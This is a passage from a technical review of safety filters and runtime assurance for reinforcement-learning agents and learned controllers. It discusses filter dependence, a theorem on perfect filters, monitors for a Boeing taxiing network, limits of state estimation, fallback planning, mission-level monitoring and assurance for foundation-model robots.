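Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes come to depend on the filter, and that training with one always carries this risk. Penalties usually reduced it. In the three-dimensional task, agents trained with penalties under the implicit switch successfully docked in 89% of runs with the filter and 92% without it. In the pendulum task, agents did not come to depend on the filter when they recorded their proposals.

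Part of the drop in success when the filter is turned off reflects the filter's ability to rescue a poor agent, rather than learned dependence. PPO agents trained with neither a filter nor penalties could not have learned to rely on a filter, yet their success fell from 73% to 27% in the test with the implicit switch.

The explicit switch gave the best results, which Hamilton and colleagues attribute to its late interventions. Because a switch doesn't intervene until the last moment, the agent gathers more varied experience than it would under a barrier filter. But the size of the penalties may also have mattered. The penalty was 0.001 for an intervention and at least 0.1 for breaking the speed limit, so an agent whose filter prevents all speeding receives only the smaller penalty.

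The explicit switch doesn't seem to have prevented all speeding. Agents that trained under it without penalties scored −22.5 on average in two dimensions, even with the filter on, and only the speeding penalty is large enough to produce such a score. The comparable average for the implicit switch was +2.0. Agents in the penalty set-up may therefore have learned to slow down because the explicit switch let them exceed the limit and be penalized for it. The group left the effect of penalty size to future work.

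Chance also had a large effect. The study includes four sets of two-dimensional results for PPO agents trained with speeding penalties but no filter. These sets should have differed only by chance, yet their docking rates with the filter off ranged from 68% to 93%. Ten agents per set-up are enough to distinguish 1 violation from 150, but not to rank filters whose success rates are ten percentage points apart.

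### Recorded corrections and constant interventions

Recording the executed action made PPO fail almost completely. The trained agents docked in at most 3% of runs with the filter on and never with it off. In two dimensions with the explicit switch, the average correction was 12.8, although each thruster command had to lie between −1 and 1. The network's proposals had apparently drifted far outside the permitted range, much as the on-policy example would suggest.

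The algorithms are hard to compare on docking because SAC rarely succeeded. The group attributes this partly to reward values chosen with PPO in mind. The pendulum gives a clearer comparison because both algorithms could learn the task. Out of a maximum score of 1,000, SAC agents that recorded executed actions scored about 985 with or without the filter. PPO agents that did the same scored 851 with it and 307 without it, compared with about 988 in PPO's other set-ups.

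In the study's three-dimensional task, the implicit barrier filter was overly restrictive and intervened at practically every step. PPO agents trained with speeding penalties and no filter docked in 80% of runs without a filter, but in only 3% with this one on. Agents trained under this filter in three different ways all got the same average score with it on, because their proposed actions had almost no influence on the spacecraft.

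For PPO, training without a filter but with penalties for violations was consistently among the best ways to produce an agent that performs well without a filter. When the machine must also stay safe during training, Hamilton and colleagues recommend using a filter and penalizing the agent when the filter intervenes. They conclude that a well-designed reward generally matters more for learning than safe exploration does.

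*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a clearer benefit from a filter. Its agents choose a command and how long to wait before sending the next one, and longer waits save communication. Removing the filter and its penalty shortened the average wait from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 on a cart with a pole, and from 0.281 to 0.222 on a quadrotor. The experiment removed both at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

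### Replace, project or mask?

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compares three ways of handling unsafe actions. *Replacement* substitutes a safe action for the unsafe one, *projection* substitutes the safe action closest to it, and *masking* lets the agent choose only from safe actions.

All three were tested with the same safe set on a pendulum and on a simulated quadrotor that moved in a vertical plane. The tests used four algorithms, one in two versions, with ten random seeds for each. The filtered agents never broke a safety rule, while the unfiltered ones kept breaking rules even after their performance had levelled off.

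On the quadrotor, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones gave the highest average reward and needed the fewest interventions. In the car example, if the permitted accelerations run from −1 to −0.5, projection turns every unsafe proposal into −0.5, the riskiest permitted choice, while a random replacement could fall anywhere in that range. Krasowski and colleagues found that projecting to the edge often left fewer safe actions at the next step. After several unsafe proposals in a row, the agent had very few to choose from.

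Agents penalized for interventions got the highest reward with both replacement and projection, and they outperformed the average unfiltered agent. Recording the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement, particularly for PPO. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that replacement changes actions more, so the executed action is less likely to be one the policy would have chosen. They recommend recording executed actions only with off-policy algorithms.

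### A filter that costs nothing in the long run

These experiments do not show whether a filter must limit what an agent can eventually achieve. A perfect filter, as Hsu and colleagues defined it, never rules out the best safe policy. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent training under such a filter can also learn to perform as well as that policy.

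Let Ω\* be the largest possible safe set, and let *A*safe(*s*) contain the actions that are certain to keep the plant in Ω\* from state *s*. A filter φ turns a proposed action *a* into an executed action φ(*s*, *a*). In this notation, the filter is perfect if

- φ(*s*, *a*) is always in *A*safe(*s*), and
- φ(*s*, *a*) = *a* whenever *a* is already in *A*safe(*s*).

The *filtered environment* is the plant and filter combined. The agent proposes *a* and receives *r*(*s*, φ(*s*, *a*)), the reward for the executed action. The theorem has three parts:

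1. The plant stays in Ω\* throughout training, whatever the agent proposes.
2. An algorithm that converges in ordinary environments of this type also converges in the filtered one.
3. If a policy comes within ε of the best possible total reward in the filtered environment, the policy and filter together come within ε of the best *safe* policy in the original one.

Most of the proof consists of comparing two equations. Let *V*(*s*) be the best expected total reward from state *s*, with each later step's reward multiplied by another factor of γ, which is less than 1. In the filtered environment,

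*V*(*s*) = max over all *a* of [*r*(*s*, φ(*s*, *a*)) + γ E *V*(*s*′)].

Here *s*′ is the next state and E denotes the average over chance events. In the original environment, where the agent may choose only safe actions,

*V*(*s*) = max over *a* in *A*safe(*s*) of [*r*(*s*, *a*) + γ E *V*(*s*′)].

A perfect filter never outputs an unsafe action and passes every safe action the agent proposes, so both equations maximize over the same executed actions. With bounded rewards, an equation of this kind has only one solution, so the best achievable values are equal. The third part follows because the agent's reward in the filtered environment is defined as what the agent and filter earn together in the original one.

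The theorem doesn't rule out an agent that depends on the filter. In the two-action example, an agent that always proposes acceleration is optimal as long as the filter is on. The same example shows why penalizing unsafe proposals needn't reduce the best achievable reward. For every unsafe proposal, the agent could make a safe one that leads to the same executed action without a penalty, so the penalty only gives the agent a reason to prefer the safe proposal.

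### Conditions that real filters break

Most filters enforce a safe set smaller than the largest possible one. For example, if a car's fallback controller brakes at only half strength, the filter must rule out some speeds that would be safe with full braking, and training can't change that. If such a filter doesn't alter permitted actions, the same proof shows that the agent can reach the best performance the filter allows, but this may be far below the best safe performance.

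**No unnecessary changes.** Barrier filters also alter some safe commands.

The filter must be fixed, meaning that its output depends only on the current state and the proposed action. A filter that updates its model during training breaks this condition. A latched switch also breaks it unless the agent's state includes which controller is active, since that affects the switch's output.

The proof applies only if the agent records the actions it proposes, so it doesn't cover the PPO agents that recorded the executed actions. The algorithm must also explore enough to converge, and the theorem gives no bound on how long convergence takes.

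Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated wheeled robot with two tasks. In one it drove to a goal among four pillars, and in the other it followed a circle as fast as possible inside a square wall. Both of their filters used a learned fallback. One simulated up to 100 steps of a recovery to check that the robot would stop, and the other used a neural network's estimate of whether the state was safe.

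The simulating filter allowed no violations in five runs of each task. The network-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either unfiltered SAC or CPO, an algorithm that limits the expected number of violations instead of preventing each one. Both filtered agents matched or exceeded the final reward of the other two. On the circle task, the agent with the simulating filter also learned faster and earned more reward than unfiltered SAC, perhaps because it wasted less time on actions that led into the wall.

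These results show that an imperfect filter can do little or no harm to learning on a simple task. But the violation counts cover only the agent's training, which took 100,000 steps for the goal task and 150,000 for the circle task. They leave out the 2 million simulator steps used to train the fallback beforehand. The group also tried several thresholds for the network-based filter and kept the one with the best results, which gave that filter the kind of advantage Hamilton and colleagues criticise.

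### Different filters, different tests

The sharpest disagreement about reward comes from differences between the filters. Oh and colleagues found no loss of reward with filters that usually did not intervene, while Hamilton and colleagues found an almost total loss with one that overrode nearly every command. Both results are compatible with the theorem, because the second filter was far from perfect.

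Studies disagree about whether to train with a filter mainly because they test agents differently. Hamilton and colleagues tested agents without the filter and found that training with penalties alone worked best. Krasowski and colleagues tested them with the filter in place and found that training with both a filter and penalties worked best. Testing with the filter is more relevant for a machine that will always have one, but testing without it matters if engineers plan to remove the filter or worry that it might fail.

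Which filter looks better also depends on when performance is measured. In Hamilton and colleagues' docking experiments, agents trained with barrier filters first succeeded sooner, but those trained with switches reached high scores sooner. The theorem doesn't show which is better because it covers only performance after unlimited training.

### Learning the filter and the agent together

A perfect filter requires knowledge of the plant that engineers often lack. The method in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) starts with a definition of failure and some initial data, and learns the rest in repeated rounds.

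1. The system trains a model of the plant that also estimates where its own predictions are uncertain.
2. It trains a filter inside this model. The filter earns 1 for every step that avoids both failure and uncertain regions, and pays a large penalty for entering either. It also pays a small cost for ruling out more actions than necessary.
3. It trains the agent under this filter, using both the model and the real environment.
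4. It adds the new data and starts again. The model is now reliable in more places, so the next filter can allow more.

The filter describes the permitted actions with a short list of numbers. For the car, this is a single number between −1 and 1. Its sign gives the direction of the permitted commands, and its size gives the share of commands ruled out. For example, −0.75 rules out three quarters of the range from −1 to 1, leaving accelerations between −1 and −0.5. The filter then sends the permitted command closest to the agent's.

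On a cart-pole system and a simulated walking robot, this method had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than established methods and performed as well or better. The filter changes every round, which breaks one of the theorem's conditions. But the system retrains the agent from scratch each time, so the agent doesn't have to unlearn habits from an older filter.

Failures still occur because the filter's reliability depends on the model's accuracy. Eisele and colleagues aim for a high probability of safety over a limited time, not a guarantee for all time. Their method also has no verified fallback controller, so safety depends on a learned filter.

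## Where does the pattern fail to protect?

A filter can let the plant do harm even if the filter's hardware never fails and the plant is never damaged. Its estimate of the plant's state may be wrong, or it may have no safe command to send. Its rule may leave out something important, and some dangers are hard to write as rules about physical states.

### When the state is a guess

The car's decision module needs the car's speed and its distance from the wall. In the worked examples it always had exact values for both, but a real machine has to estimate them from sensors. Sometimes a neural network makes the estimate, and that network may be the part that most needs guarding.

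*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes TaxiNet, a Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network takes each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A handwritten controller turns these two numbers into a steering command. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

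Verifying the controller would not be enough. If the network estimates that the aircraft is two metres left of the line when it is on the line, a correct controller will steer it two metres to the right. A filter that used the same estimate would let the command through.

Collins Aerospace, an aviation electronics company, built a guard for a Boeing taxiing system of this kind under Assured Autonomy, a DARPA program on safety guarantees for machines with learned components. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes four monitors:

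- **GPS.** This monitor adds up velocity measurements to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline. It is the preferred source.
- **Conventional computer vision.** This one finds the painted line by detecting edges and patterns. The guard uses it when GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and also uses it to correct the GPS position.
- **Inertial.** This one adds up acceleration measurements, starting from the best estimate of the other two. The guard uses it only when both are unavailable.
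- **Network confidence.** This one checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data, which helps the system return to normal after an intervention.

The inertial monitor is the last choice because its errors grow quickly. If its measurement of sideways acceleration is off by a constant 0.01 metres per second squared, its position estimate is off by half a metre after 10 seconds and by 1.5 metres after about 17 seconds.

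A selector picks the most confident estimate of position. A contingency manager uses that estimate to command normal speed, slow or halt, depending on where the aircraft is and where it would stop. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. It also prevents some unnecessary stops on the runway. Cofer treats avoiding such stops as a safety requirement, along with staying on the pavement. Collins generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness.

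To test the monitors, the engineers deliberately trained the network badly. They trained one version only on morning images and had it steer at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and had it steer at noon. In both demonstrations, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

A joint test with the University of California, Berkeley, the contractor SGT and Boeing used a small real aircraft. According to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), the aircraft steered around an obstacle, and when something obscured the camera feed, it stopped until it could safely continue.

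These tests show that the guard can catch faults its designers chose. Neither Cofer's slides nor DARPA's account gives the number of runs or the rate of missed faults, so they don't show how often it would catch other faults. The task also suits this kind of guard, because GPS can independently measure the same quantity as the network. Cofer asks whether engineers can always define monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. A network that recognises pedestrians, for example, has no equivalent of GPS to check it.

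When no independent measurement is available, engineers can train a detector to recognise images that the network handles badly. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) tried this on TaxiNet, with a fallback that slows the aircraft whenever the detector raises an alarm. In simulated runs where TaxiNet alone left the runway, the fallback kept the aircraft on it. But the detector did badly on a runway whose yellow lines confused TaxiNet, because the detector's training data contained no such runway. The detector and the network can therefore fail for the same reason.

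*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) offers a partial reply. In its simulation, a network trained on clear mornings steered an aircraft well until it started to rain, and then the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs. The paper's method works with any detector, even a poor one, and uses recorded failures to set the sensitivity of its alarm. A poor detector then raises more false alarms, but the guarantee still holds.

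Suppose the engineers record *n* runs in which the network's error exceeded its limit. If the new conditions come from the same mix as the recorded ones, the system stays safe for a whole run with probability at least

1 − δ − 1/(*n* + 1),

where δ is a risk that the engineers choose. A 95% guarantee needs at least 20 recorded failures, since with fewer the last term alone uses up the permitted 5%. The number doesn't depend on how complicated the network is. However, engineers have to know what kinds of conditions to expect and collect failures in them. If the conditions change again, the guarantee weakens by an amount that nobody can tightly bound without further assumptions.

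### Two states that look the same

More careful engineering can improve an estimate, but Wan and colleagues prove that no filter can avoid a certain trade-off. Take two possible states of the plant and a command that is safe in one and unsafe in the other. Let

- α be the chance that the filter approves something unsafe when the plant is in the second state,
- β be the chance that it refuses the command when the plant is in the first state, where the command is safe, and
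- δ measure how well the sensors can tell the states apart, from 0 for identical readings to 1 for readings that never overlap.

Then, for every possible filter,

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

Suppose the car is moving at speed 1.9, and its distance from the wall is either 1.9 or 2.1. If it coasts for 0.1 time units, it can still stop in time from the greater distance but not from the shorter one. If the sensor gives the same readings in both cases, δ is 0, and a filter that approves coasting at most 1% of the time when it is unsafe must refuse it at least 99% of the time when it is safe. If the sensor is somewhat informative and δ is 0.3, the filter must still refuse safe coasting at least 69% of the time.

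The car is still safe despite the theorem, because full braking works from both distances. The filter can send a command that is safe in every state the plant might be in, or engineers can show in advance that the plant will never reach the dangerous state. If neither is possible, the fallback has to take over, and it has to work without information about which state the plant is in. Poor sensors therefore reduce performance but not safety, as long as the filter has an accurate measure of its uncertainty.

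Uncertainty about the system's state is easy to underestimate. Wan and colleagues give the example of a state with 13 numbers, each with its own 95% interval. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 13 intervals contain the true values is only about 51%.

A second problem arises when the program that proposes commands can try again after a rejection. The earlier example, in which ten tries turned a 5% error rate into a 40% chance of a mistake, assumed independent errors. With 50 tries, the chance would be 92%. If the monitor errs on either all of the proposals or none of them, retrying adds no risk. If its mistakes never coincide, the risk for ten tries rises to 50%. An engineer who knows only the 5% figure can't tell which case applies.

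This can happen even if the program isn't malicious, because many planners generate a batch of candidates and use the best one that passes the filter. The guarantee therefore has to cover every command the filter would admit. It then holds even against a program that has access to the true state and searches for the filter's mistakes.

Wan and colleagues extend this to a complete run. If the chance of admitting any unsafe command at step *t* is at most α*t*, and η covers the remaining risk in the fallback and the design, the chance of breaking a safety rule is at most

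α1 + α2 + … + α*T* + η.

Small risks add up over many decisions. A filter that acts ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions in an hour, so a risk of one in a million per decision only limits the total risk for that hour to 3.6%. One solution is to prove that the estimated range of states contains the true state throughout the run, then calculate the permitted commands from that range without random sampling. The only remaining statistical risk is that the range doesn't contain the true state.

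The result also requires that the program send commands only through the filter, and that the filter not relax its checks when the program reports high confidence, since a bad program could always report high confidence. Simplex is a special case with one proposal per step and a perfectly known state. The paper contains only proofs, no experiments, and the hard work of producing a reliable range of states from camera images still has to be done.

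### When no command is safe

A filter needs something safe to do when it rejects a command. Three machines show how much this varies.

A car can usually stop, and once stopped on an empty road it can stay there indefinitely, so stopping is a good fallback.

An aircraft can use stopping as a fallback for only part of its journey. Suppose one accelerates at 2 metres per second squared along a 2,000-metre runway and can brake at 3. After 1,200 metres it is moving at about 69 metres per second and needs the remaining 800 metres to stop. Beyond that point the only fallback is to take off, which depends on the engines. Once airborne, it can circle only until its fuel runs out. Cofer lists the decisions to reject a take-off and to abandon a landing among the later problems for the Assured Autonomy work. Both are harder to guard than taxiing because the safe response changes from one moment to the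 next.

For some tasks, stopping is dangerous. A pacemaker has to keep working, so the System-Level Simplex version needed a fallback that could keep the heart beating. In the Neural Simplex experiment, the artificial pancreas's fallback turns off the insulin pump. This prevents an overdose, but leaving the pump off too long is also unsafe because a patient with type 1 diabetes needs insulin.

Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance where it is unnecessary. Even where it is needed, the lack of a fallback is a reason not to rely on it, because a monitor alone can raise an alarm but can't provide the Simplex guarantee.

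The best safeguard is to make the machine keep a safe fallback available while it works. Sinha and colleagues use the example of a delivery drone that relies on a camera to avoid obstacles. If the camera system fails, the drone should land, but landing on a busy road would be dangerous. Their planner therefore allows a command only if the drone could still reach a safe landing place without the camera.

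In a simulation, the drone had to cross a road to reach its goal. It first kept the landing area on the near side within reach, then slowed down and crossed once it had found a plan that would reach the far side. A drone that looked for a landing place only after its camera system failed had to come down on the road. In another simulation, the camera system failed during a landing. The drone with a fallback plan climbed away, while one that assumed the system would always work crashed.

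Both simulations gave the planner a perfect failure alarm, so they test planning but not detecting failures. The method also needs a safe landing place. If the road were so wide that no plan could get the drone from the middle to either side, the planner would have to keep it from crossing.

### A safe drive to nowhere

A filter enforces only the rules that someone has written. Suppose a delivery car has 10 units of fuel, a checkpoint 4 units away and a destination 5 units beyond that. A detour of 2 units leaves it with 8 units of fuel for a journey that needs 9. The detour never brings the car near a collision, so an ordinary filter approves all of it.

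In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) tested this kind of failure in a driving simulator. Each mission had required checkpoints, forbidden areas, a destination and a limited fuel budget. The researchers injected faults into the high-level commands, such as telling the car to skip a checkpoint, enter a forbidden area or waste so much time that it could no longer finish.

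The monitor simulates several steps ahead and rejects a command if the car would break a driving rule or the mission would become impossible. The fallback then slows the car and keeps it in its lane. The table shows averages over 108 runs for each method.

| Method | Missions completed | Impossible missions detected | Entries into forbidden areas | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No runtime assurance | 44% | 0% | 31% | 0 |
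| Simplex with driving rules only | 44% | 0% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Prediction with driving rules only | 48% | 0% | 31% | 2.8 |
| Mission rules, present state only | 44% | 41% | 29% | 30.3 |
| Mission rules with prediction | 73% | 59% | 15% | 5.4 |

The Simplex version detected nothing because it had no rule about missions. The monitor in the fourth row had the mission rules but checked only the present state. It intervened about 30 times per run, yet the car completed no more missions than an unguarded one. By the time the monitor detected a broken rule, it was usually too late to save the mission. The car that crashes because its module tests only the present state has the same problem.

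In a smaller test of 36 runs per method, a neural network trained to drive by reinforcement learning issued the commands. It completed 28% of missions alone, 25% with a filter for driving rules, and 75% with the mission-level monitor.

The results support adding mission rules, but the test favoured the monitor because the injected faults were of the kinds it was built to detect. The fallback was also weak. In all 30 failed runs that Tsai and Hariri examined, the fallback took over but didn't rescue the mission, and in 24 of them the car also broke a driving rule. Slowing down in lane can't make up for a missed checkpoint, and it doesn't always prevent a collision in dense traffic. It is also uncertain how often the monitor intervenes unnecessarily. The success rates in its fault-free tests ranged from 67% to 100% and were all multiples of one sixth, which suggests very few runs.

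The switching mechanism is not at fault here. The rover in Component-based Simplex already had a similar mission rule, about battery charge. Engineers can add fuel, checkpoints and forbidden areas to the state and predict them like speed and distance. It is harder to notice which rules are missing, because the filter doesn't flag them. The Simplex version in this experiment rarely intervened, so someone who looked only at its interventions might have concluded that the driving was going well.

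### Dangers that depend on meaning

Some rules are difficult to add, unlike the one for the car and the wall, which needed only a sensor and one equation. When a household robot hands a person a bottle, its position, speed and grip can be identical whether the bottle contains water or bleach. An engineer could in principle add the contents to the robot's state and forbid the states in which a thirsty person is holding bleach. But the filter would then have to detect bleach, infer that the person means to drink it, and predict what the person will do next.

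The theorem of Wan and colleagues applies here too. If the two bottles look identical to the robot, a filter that almost never lets it hand over bleach must almost always block it from handing over water, unless the robot can find out more before it acts.

This problem becomes more pressing as engineers equip robots and vehicles with *foundation models*, large models that can perform many tasks. Such a model can interpret a scene and an instruction in ordinary language, so it can choose among far more actions than a controller that only steers. Zheng and colleagues point out that safety requirements concern things like objects, their relations and their changes over time, whereas a neural network works with pixels and internal numbers that have no obvious meaning.

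In the proposed Foundation Model Assurance Stack, the foundation model helps interpret scenes and make plans but doesn't control the machine directly.

1. The model turns sensor data into a *symbolic world model*, an explicit description of the objects present, their properties and how they relate to one another.
2. A contract specifies what each part of the description means and when it should be reliable. For a pedestrian, the description should include the supporting evidence, the position, the time for which it is valid and the degree of uncertainty. If the model can't tell what something is, it has to report "unknown".
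3. Conventional tools reason about this description, and engineers test and verify the parts for which they can write a formal specification.
4. During operation, a Simplex layer monitors the learned controller. A verified controller takes over, or a shield intervenes, if the system is about to break a constraint.

For the robot with the bottle, the description might contain "bottle, contents unknown", and a rule could forbid handing an unknown liquid to anyone. This would improve on a filter that uses only positions and speeds. A foundation model could also help draft such rules, although Zheng and colleagues want independent checks on whatever it produces.

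The stack is a research agenda, and Zheng and colleagues do not demonstrate a guarantee for a complete system. They acknowledge that the link between sensor data and symbols is often incomplete in open environments, and that better perception alone can't remove the uncertainty. If the model confidently labels the bleach as water, the robot will hand it over even if every later check works correctly. The Simplex layer would apply a sound rule to a false description, as would a filter for the taxiing aircraft that relied on the network's own estimate of the centreline. The aircraft had GPS as a second source, but engineers don't yet have a comparable way to check most of a foundation model's description of a scene.
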